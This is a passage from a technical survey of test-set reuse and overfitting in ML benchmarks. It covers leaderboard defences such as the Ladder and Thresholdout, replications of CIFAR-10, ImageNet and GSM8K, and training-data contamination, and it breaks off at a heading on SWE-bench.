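This guarantee is weak for an actual contest. With 100,000 test items and 1,000 submissions, the theorem with the best margin allows an error of up to about 7.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 0.7 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where its error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of $k$ random sheets. In that simulation, they used a version that sets the margin at each step with a significance test they call primarily heuristic.

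They also reran a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 submissions by 200 teams. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred, so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable, but not that the contest needed it.

Researchers have since found two weaknesses. A participant with several accounts can collect several sets of feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the organiser's test set may have to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Hardt found a way to keep getting feedback with a single account. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items first gets them wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more with each sheet of random answers. Each submission beats the last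 by enough to earn a published score, which reveals how well the random answers did.

Hardt's remedy, the *Shaky Ladder*, adds random noise both to the comparison with the old best score and to the published score. On a test of $n$ items, its error falls roughly as $n^{-0.4}$, slightly faster than the Ladder's. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the attack. That is about 1 percentage point on a test of 100,000 items but more than 9 on a test of 1,000, so a small benchmark would become mostly useless for ranking.

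### The reusable holdout

The Ladder suits a contest, but a researcher who is developing a model usually wants to know more than whether the latest version is the best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method for this case, which they call Thresholdout. The researcher has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout only through a program. A question might be how often a certain model is right, or how strongly a certain variable goes with the outcome. For each question:

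1. The program computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between the two with a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the researcher gets the training-set answer.
4. If it is above, the researcher gets the holdout answer with fresh noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget $B$.
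5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In step 3, the researcher learns only that the training-set answer was about right, which reveals very little about the holdout. In step 4, the noise protects the holdout through *differential privacy*, a data-protection technique which ensures that replacing any single item would hardly change the probability of any answer. A researcher can overfit the holdout only by picking up the peculiarities of its particular items, and these answers would have been nearly the same with other items in their place.

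The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponentially large in the size of the holdout, provided that the number of times the researcher overfits to the training set grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. Frequent overfitting therefore uses up the budget, but a researcher who mostly avoids it can keep asking questions almost indefinitely.

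Dwork and colleagues tried it on artificial data with 10,000 training points, 10,000 holdout points and 10,000 variables, none related to the outcome. A simulated analyst picked the 500 variables most correlated with the outcome in the training set, after checking that each was also correlated strongly enough, and with the same sign, in the holdout. The analyst then built a classifier from them and scored it on the same holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%. In a real project, checking variables on held-out data would seem like a proper precaution. When the analyst used the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted it, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

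Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that these runs used much less noise than their proof requires. With the constants in their theorem, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten failures, would require a holdout of about 70 million items. The proof shows that safe reuse is possible in principle, but the case for using the method on an ordinary dataset rests mainly on simulations. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method that returns only pass or fail, a form of feedback one could give to AI research agents too.

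Both defences save data by leaving some questions without a precise answer. Answering all $k$ questions accurately, when each may depend on earlier answers, is harder. If the scores are exact, the test set must grow in proportion to $k$ to withstand the attack. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began the formal study of the subject, reports that adding noise to the answers reduces the required growth to the square root of $k$, and that no computationally practical method can do much better on arbitrary questions.

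### Leaderboards with many criteria

Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder might also explain why reusing a test set sometimes does little harm. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, they act as though an organiser were running the Ladder, even though every exact score is public. Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this explanation depends on there being a single "best".

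Many leaderboards for language models now report separate scores for tasks such as mathematics, coding and translation. A user who cares mostly about coding will weight these scores differently from one who wants a translator, so the two may rank different models first. Suppose three models arrive in turn, with error rates on two tasks of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). The second model beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model was the best under some weighting when it arrived, so an organiser who wants to serve every user has to publish something about all three.

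Allouah and Duchi ask how large a test set has to be so that, for any weighting a user requests, the reported best score is close to the true one. With $d$ criteria, $k$ adaptive submissions and a fixed target accuracy, the required size $n_\star$ grows as follows:

$$n_\star \sim \begin{cases} \log k & \text{for any fixed } d \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{once } d \ge C \log k \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the number of submissions rises from a thousand to a million, $\log k$ doubles, while $\sqrt{k}$ increases about 32 times. The constant hidden in the upper line can itself grow exponentially with $d$, so "fixed" is only comforting when $d$ is small. The lower line is the same rate as for answering $k$ arbitrary questions, which means that the advantage of tracking only the best has disappeared.

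The reason is that several criteria can allow many more records than a single scale. On a single scale, each record must lower one number by at least the margin $\eta$, so there can only be about $1/\eta$ records. Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* of several criteria as the largest number of models that can take turns being the best by a fixed margin, each under some weighting. They prove that this capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, $d$, so all $k$ submissions can set records with a number of criteria proportional to $\log k$. An attacker can plan the submissions so that each one leads under a weighting chosen beforehand. The published "best score" is then always the score of the newest submission, and the attacker learns as much as if the organiser had published every score. In one simulation, 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 submissions, and the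 resulting error was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting. The $\sqrt{k}$ rate holds even if the leaderboard names only the winner and gives no score.

The result depends heavily on letting users mix criteria freely. If they can ask only for the best model on one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to $d$, and the test set must grow with $\sqrt{k}$ only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also give a *Frontier Ladder*, which keeps a model's scores only if they improve on the earlier ones by a margin under some allowed weighting, and adds noise to what it publishes. It achieves the logarithmic rate for a fixed number of criteria, but no method can avoid square-root growth when there are many criteria.

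They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, splitting the questions into a reused part that supplied the feedback and a held-out part for checking. For each benchmark they took two existing models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of the two models at random. As in the attack with answer sheets, the final router used a majority vote, sending each question to the model chosen by most of the routers whose published results looked good. They compared two kinds of feedback. With *scalar* feedback, the attacker sees a router's score only when it beats the previous best overall average. With *Pareto* feedback, the attacker sees a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

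The score gap below is the largest difference between the best score on the reused questions and on the held-out ones, at the 90th percentile of 250 trials. A false win means the final router came first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap in points, Pareto / scalar | False wins, Pareto / scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
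| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Pareto feedback was worse than scalar feedback on every benchmark. The difference was largest on HELM Lite, where the attacker saw about 13,000 routers' scores under Pareto feedback and almost none under scalar feedback.

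The scalar figures for the other three benchmarks look alarming for a supposedly safe form of feedback. Only about two routers per trial set a record in those attacks, so there was little to combine. Most of the false wins probably came from simply selecting the best of thousands of random mixtures, on tests with as few as 204 reused questions. Requiring a clear margin of improvement helps. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to improve by more than half a point before its scores appeared, false wins fell to 8% with scalar feedback but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. However, large margins also hide real improvements.

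The attacks used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 for LiveBench, which took little computation because every router could be scored from saved results. A real leaderboard would probably not accept so many entries from one team. But false wins under Pareto feedback rose quickly with the number of submissions and then levelled off, so a smaller attack might do almost as well.

Ordinary developers do not submit random mixtures and vote among them, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work runs into this problem. They accept that the evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle contests is mostly reassuring, but it concerns leaderboards with one main score. They suggest that settling the question for language models would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions.

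## What happens to models on newly collected test sets

The majority-vote attack shows the worst that reusing a test set can do, but textbooks warned that ordinary reuse can do damage too. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) quotes a standard statistics textbook, according to which the test error of a model chosen by reusing the test set will understate the true error, "sometimes substantially".

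Researchers can check whether models have overfitted to a benchmark by collecting new test items and scoring existing models on them. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old items, scores should fall on the new ones, and fall most for the latest models, which come after the most rounds of tuning. In the extreme case, true accuracy would have stopped rising long ago while the reported records kept improving. Most studies that looked for this pattern appeared between 2018 and 2022, before today's large language models.

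### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, first tried this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points, with smaller drops for newer models. A year later, Recht and colleagues tested more models and added ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took new images from the original sources, a large collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, following the instructions given to the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them almost the same task as the original project. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

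| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features, no deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10: early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

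Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. With accuracy $a$ in per cent, two straight lines describe the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\;\; a_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet:}\;\; a_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are above 1. If later models had overfitted more, the slopes should be below 1, because part of each gain on the old test set would have been lost on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that test-set reuse is an unlikely cause of the drops, and that more accurate models are also more robust.

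The claim about robustness depends on the scale. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy over the whole test set is

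$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Making all images harder by the same amount lowers $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ equally for every classifier, but a classifier near 100% accuracy loses fewer percentage points than one in the middle of the range. For the three CIFAR-10 models in the table, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ falls by about 0.45, so a uniform increase in difficulty is enough to explain the slope of 1.69. For the three ImageNet models, the fall grows slightly, from 0.31 to 0.36, which could come from a wider spread of difficulty in the new images or from a little overfitting. Newer models are no more robust than old ones on this scale, but there is no sign of the large and growing losses that would be expected from the textbook warning.

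Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show whether reusing the test set inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would look the same either way. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the first.

### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder. They measured each image's *selection frequency*, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who agreed that it showed its class. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. The main set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test set. The drop was only 3.2 points on the second set, which included only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. On the third,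 made up of the ten most-selected images of each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets had correct labels, yet a minor decision about which images to keep could move accuracy by 14 points.

The drop was puzzling because the main set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original images, and so should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. They compared it to taking a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, and flipping each coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and so have the same record as the rigged coins, but over the next ten flips it will land heads only about half the time.

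Recht and colleagues had about ten votes per image. ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear images, whereas the new Flickr pool still contained many. A new image with a high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be an unclear one that had received lucky votes. This is regressional Goodhart, in an experiment designed to look for overfitting. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, only a share

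$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

of the new test set has the intended mix of clear and unclear images when each image gets $n$ votes. The rest looks like the unfiltered pool, whose shape depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With their illustrative values of 2 for both, ten votes give 71% and forty votes give 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear. The researchers estimate that this difference explains 8.1 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop they measured, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained. The estimate depends on the correction method. The new votes alone leave 5.7 points unexplained, and a standard bias correction leaves 4.6. As a check, they rebuilt the test set with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, and the drop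 grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the images, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. Unless the new images were easier in some other way, reusing the test set has probably inflated ImageNet scores by at most about 5 points on average, and perhaps not at all.

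How people pick the images also matters on a larger scale. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching web captions, without choosing images by their appearance, and ImageNet models did significantly worse on this version. They attribute the drop to people favouring stereotypical images when they choose by looking. This preference would widen the setting gap even if nobody had reused the test set.

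### Kaggle contests and question answering

Kaggle's contests avoid most of the problems of rebuilding a dataset because the final ranking uses test examples that gave competitors no feedback. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared this ranking with the public one in over one hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The contests covered different kinds of data, models and measures of error.

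The Kaggle results partly address a gap in the ImageNet study. If ordinary tuning inflated every score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but scores on the two Kaggle test sets would still differ. The finding describes the general pattern, though, and participants in an individual contest could still overfit to a small public test set. Each contest also has an end date, whereas researchers had worked on CIFAR-10 for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues tested it.

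Miller reports a similar study of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a program reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers questions about it. Between 2016 and 2022, the best score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from around 50 to over 95. Miller and his collaborators repeated the original procedure to make a new test set and found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. They also made three test sets from other kinds of text, on which every model did much worse. Because the same models were run on all the new test sets, the results separate the fresh-data gap, which was too small to notice, from the setting gap, which was large.

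Plotting models' new scores against their old ones again gave a straight line on the new kinds of text. Miller then compared more than 100,000 models across 60 changes of data in vision and language, and for most of these changes a model's old score closely predicted its new one. Training method, model size and amount of training data made little difference to this relationship. Models that did better on the old data usually did better on the new data too, but nearly every model's score fell.

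### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

While these studies look for overfitting in existing work, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced it deliberately in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They studied *hyperparameters*, the settings a researcher chooses for a training run, such as how much the model changes after each mistake. Researchers are supposed to choose these with a *validation set*, a separate portion of data, and leave the test set for the final score. In practice many use one set for both, often because benchmark organisers keep the official test labels secret. Google's developers of the language model BERT, for example, reported some of their results on the same data they had used to choose their settings.

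For each network design, Fregonara and colleagues did the following:

1. They split the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. They trained the design with 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings, including the random seed.
3. They picked the combination with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.
4. They compared the test scores of the two picks.

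They repeated this 30 times for each of eight designs on each of five datasets, for a total of 36,000 trained models. MNIST-1D is a small artificial dataset modelled on the MNIST handwritten digits. RTE, MRPC and CoLA are yes/no language tasks in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The gap and the noise below are averages over the eight designs.

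| Dataset | Test examples | Same combination picked | Gap in points | Run-to-run noise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 40% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| RTE | 509 | 25% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 750 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 19% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

When both rules pick the same combination, tuning on the test set gains nothing. In the other runs it usually gained a little. The average gap was smaller than the noise for 35 of the 40 pairs of design and dataset. Noise here means the standard deviation of the test score obtained without tuning on the test set, across repeats of the whole procedure with new splits, settings and seeds.

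The whole gap is bias, because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same data, so picking settings on one should work as well, on average, as picking them on the other. Results on the new CIFAR-10 images of Recht and colleagues are consistent with this. The combinations picked on the validation set scored 86.16% on those images, and the combinations picked on the test set scored 86.12%.

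Choosing the best of thirty equally good models with independent errors would give a bias of about 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC, according to the formula for the selection effect. The observed gaps are smaller, about a quarter of that on CIFAR-10 and half on MRPC, because some settings really are better and the models share many errors.

Fregonara and colleagues call the overfitting statistically significant on every dataset, but significance is easy to reach here because their measure can't be negative. The pick with the best test score can never score below the other pick on the test set. Their comparison with noise also slightly understates the bias, because a researcher can average away noise, but not bias, by repeating the experiment.

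When every design had its settings tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets. On MRPC and CoLA, two neighbouring designs swapped places, but the differences were much smaller than the noise. Fregonara and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers can tune on the test set if they say so. This is fair only if all competitors do it to a similar extent. On MRPC, without tuning on the test set, XLNet scored 84.8% and ALBERT 84.3%. ALBERT scored 85.7% when tuned on the test set, which would have put it ahead of XLNet's 84.8%.

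The search was also small. Thirty trials is common for one experiment but far fewer than a whole field runs in ten years. One design with 100 trials and larger test and validation sets gave similar results, with the same pick in 16 of 30 runs. Random search also draws its settings without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures a single round of selection, not the repeated feedback that makes the worst case so bad. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated searches could overfit more.

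### Why reuse has done so little harm

*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists as an open question why benchmarks should give valid rankings after such heavy use. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict problems in different situations.

Miller's explanation is that classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tend to make the same predictions, and he proves that this similarity protects against overfitting. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on 10,000 items. If their errors are independent, they differ in correctness on 32% of the items, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.57 points. If they differ on only 10% of the items, the standard error is 0.32 points, so chance is less likely to rank the worse model first. Under this explanation, overfitting should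 be greater when a field tries very different methods, or when someone submits random answers, as in the majority-vote attack.

Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers can reach only a small number of models. A neural network has an enormous number of possible weight settings, but researchers keep only those that a standard training method finds on a fixed training set. The error bound depends on how many models someone might submit, so it would hold again if that number were small enough. On this view, the risk of overfitting to the test set should grow when researchers can adjust a model's answers more directly.

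A related argument counts descriptions. If someone can explain a successful method in $B$ bits to an expert who has never seen the test set, there are at most $2^B$ such methods, however many trials it took to find this one. With $n$ test items, the 95% margin for all of them together is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

A description of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, gives a margin of 8.3 points on the 50,000 images that most ImageNet papers use to report their scores. That is much better than no guarantee, but the margin is larger than the differences researchers care about. By this argument, a method with a few round-number settings should generalise better than one with fifty finely tuned constants.

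The number of classes may matter too. The right answer has to beat one alternative in the attacker's vote on a yes/no test, but 999 on a test with 1,000 classes. The gain from the same attack shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of classes, so yes/no tests should be the most vulnerable. Finally, Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may ignore results that do not clearly beat the record, which limits what they learn from the test set. If so, fields where researchers copy every tiny gain should overfit more.

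The evidence does not settle which explanation matters most, and Recht and colleagues said their results gave little reason to prefer one. In many of Fregonara and colleagues' runs, both rules made the same choice. This fits the similarity explanation, or a closely related one, since good settings tend to do best on any sample. In their data, the yes/no tasks also had larger gaps relative to noise than the two image datasets with ten classes. But the yes/no tasks also started from pretrained language models, whose results vary a lot from run to run on small datasets, so the number of classes may be irrelevant. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation anyway, given the variety of the Kaggle contests.

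### Rankings and absolute scores

In response to the falling scores, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) argue in *ImageNot* that the main purpose of a benchmark is to rank models reliably, and that absolute accuracy matters less. To test this, they built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could while matching its size. ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but none of the classes appear in ImageNet. A program selected the images by their web captions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

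Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s. Since they already knew the ImageNet ranking, they could have kept adjusting a design until it matched its ImageNet rank. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs in advance and allowed changes to the search only if a model failed to train. The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. When they divided each design's accuracy on each dataset by AlexNet's, the two sets of ratios lay almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.01.

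This is strong evidence that ten years of work on ImageNet produced designs that work well on more than ImageNet. The similar size of the gains is less impressive, because it depends on comparing accuracy rather than errors. Accuracy rose by roughly half on both datasets, from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. But the best design makes about a third as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet and two thirds as many on ImageNot. Wrong labels in ImageNot probably account for some of this difference, since they limit the accuracy a model can reach.

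Model rankings also seem to change little when the metric changes. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), ImageNet models rank in largely the same order whether they get one guess per image or five, although comparisons more detailed than a ranking do depend on the metric.

The claim that model rankings carry over to new data is weakest for models that are close together. The nine designs in ImageNot were milestones, mostly with clear gaps between them. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping results. They also cite earlier work by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to smaller and older datasets. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the top ImageNet model dropped to third place on the new images and the fourth came first, with both at 72.2%. A new paper usually claims to beat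 the previous record by a small margin, and a preserved overall ranking does little to support such a claim.

A leaderboard with many tasks has no single ranking to preserve. Dehghani and colleagues found that the choice of tasks on SuperGLUE changed which model came first, even without new test items. Salaudeen and Hardt's result could still hold for each task separately, but it would not show which model is best overall.

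The nine classifier designs all trained on the same images, so a higher score reflected a better design. Companies train today's language models on different collections of text, and one model may have trained on far more material like the test than another. The gap between reported score and real quality then differs from model to model, so the ranking can be wrong as well as the scores.

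## Test material in training data and preparation for the test

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where benchmark questions and answers are often public. The training data may therefore include a test question, or many similar ones.

### Four ways to have met a question before

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. One of them asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The training data could have prepared a model for this question in several ways.

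| In the training data | Example | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The question about the letters, with the answer 624 | Yes |
| A paraphrase | A woman posts three pages to both her sisters every Monday and Friday | Yes |
| Many questions of the same form | Thousands of short problems about weekly amounts, with worked steps | Disputed |
| General study | Arithmetic textbooks | No |

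A model that has seen the exact item or a paraphrase can answer 624 without working anything out, which widens the fresh-data gap $R - F$. However, it is unclear what counts as a paraphrase. If the training data contained a version with four-page letters to three friends, whose answer is 1,248, the model could copy the method but not the number.

People disagree about whether a model should practise on many questions of the same form as the test's. Such practice resembles ordinary teaching, and users may well want a model that is good at these problems. But it can raise the score more than it raises general mathematical ability, and it makes models that haven't had it look worse than they are. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, call it "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The practice is often deliberate.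 *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks web documents by similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text. Testing on fresh questions of the same kind does not detect the practice, because it raises $F$ as well as $R$. If the benefit does not extend to the problems users bring, the practice widens the setting gap instead.

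### Searching, rewriting and altering

Developers can search training data for text that also appears in a benchmark. They usually remove documents that share too many word sequences with a test item. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K. It checked about five million pairs for identical passages, near-duplicates and matching meaning. The text used to train a large model from scratch contains far too many documents for such a detailed comparison.

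Searches for identical wording miss paraphrases and datasets derived from a benchmark without copying it, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. A search for a question will also miss its answer if the answer appears without the question. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most companies keep their training data secret.

Finding an overlap also doesn't show how much it raised the score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study of two sets of programming problems that found a score gap of 32 to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Memorisation may explain some of this gap, but problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

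Outsiders can write new questions that match the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did with images. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 problems from human writers to make GSM1k, a set matched to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people who had not written the problems saw four old ones and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Two language models trained only on older data did about equally well on both sets.

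Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, with a drop of 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

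This method can miss contamination. A model that can solve every problem gains nothing from remembering some of them, so its score won't fall on new ones. Zhang and colleagues think this may be why Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The comparison is also too noisy to detect a small effect in a single model. With 1,205 new problems and 1,319 in GSM8K's test set, the difference between two scores near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. And carefully matched items can still differ in difficulty, as the ImageNet replication showed.

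An easier method is to alter the old questions. GSM-Symbolic, released in 2024, turned GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. A model that merely recalls 624 will fail when the letters have four pages, but one that has memorised the sequence of multiplications will still pass. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A drop in score is also hard to interpret, because language models tend to make more mistakes with larger numbers even when the problem is otherwise the same.

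### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect of practice without seeing anyone's training data. They took 56 *base models*, which are language models that have not yet had the extra training that makes a chatbot, and scored them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report practices such as adding questions and answers to the main training text. Since models trained with more computation usually score higher, they fitted the equation

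$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computation used to train it, $r$ the accuracy of guessing and $\epsilon$ noise. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when $\log C$ exceeds $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is how much more accurate a newer model is than an older one trained with the same computation. This difference was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

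They then gave all 56 models the same further training, or *fine-tuning*, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and $\theta$ became small and statistically insignificant. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not simply made all models equal.

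Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the lead artificially. They fine-tuned a group of older models on the task data, which gave them a similar lead over the same models without fine-tuning. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the lead disappeared.

Another experiment changed only the format. The standard scoring on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, takes the answer that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it by the most probable continuation. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern, but memorised MMLU questions would not.

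The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking (at most 21) and 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking (at most 16). Shuffling the 56 models at random would move each by about 19 places on average, so the original rankings contained real information, but a lead of a few places meant little. The older Pythia models had scored no better than chance on either benchmark. After the same preparation, they performed about as well for their computation as the newer Qwen 1.5 models, which had looked far superior. The apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

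Practice also affects claims that abilities appear suddenly in large models. Before fine-tuning, older models began to score above chance on MMLU at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. Fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples lowered this threshold roughly 17-fold, to about $6 \times 10^{20}$. Some of the smaller models seem to have had the relevant knowledge but been unable to show it in the test's format.

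Which ranking is more useful depends on the user. A company that will train a model further for its own task should probably use the corrected ranking. Someone who will use the model without further training, on questions much like the test, benefits from the developer's preparation and has less reason to correct for it.

The correction also requires suitable practice material, which can be hard to find. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16%. Their alternative first trains the model by trial and error on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns the format. The model then answers the benchmark questions repeatedly and is rewarded for answers that match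 its own most common one, so this second stage requires no answer key.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, and to versions of it trained further in reasoning. In the published results, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on a stronger model's output, stayed ahead. Contamination from training on the benchmark's own questions seems to explain little of this, because models prepared on only half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half.

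Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, their preparation involves training on mathematics problems, which may have taught the base model some real skill. In that case, the gains were real but easy to obtain. Lack of practice can also make a score misleadingly low. On a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, their preparation raised a model's accuracy from a low level to one comparable to that of doctors.

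### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

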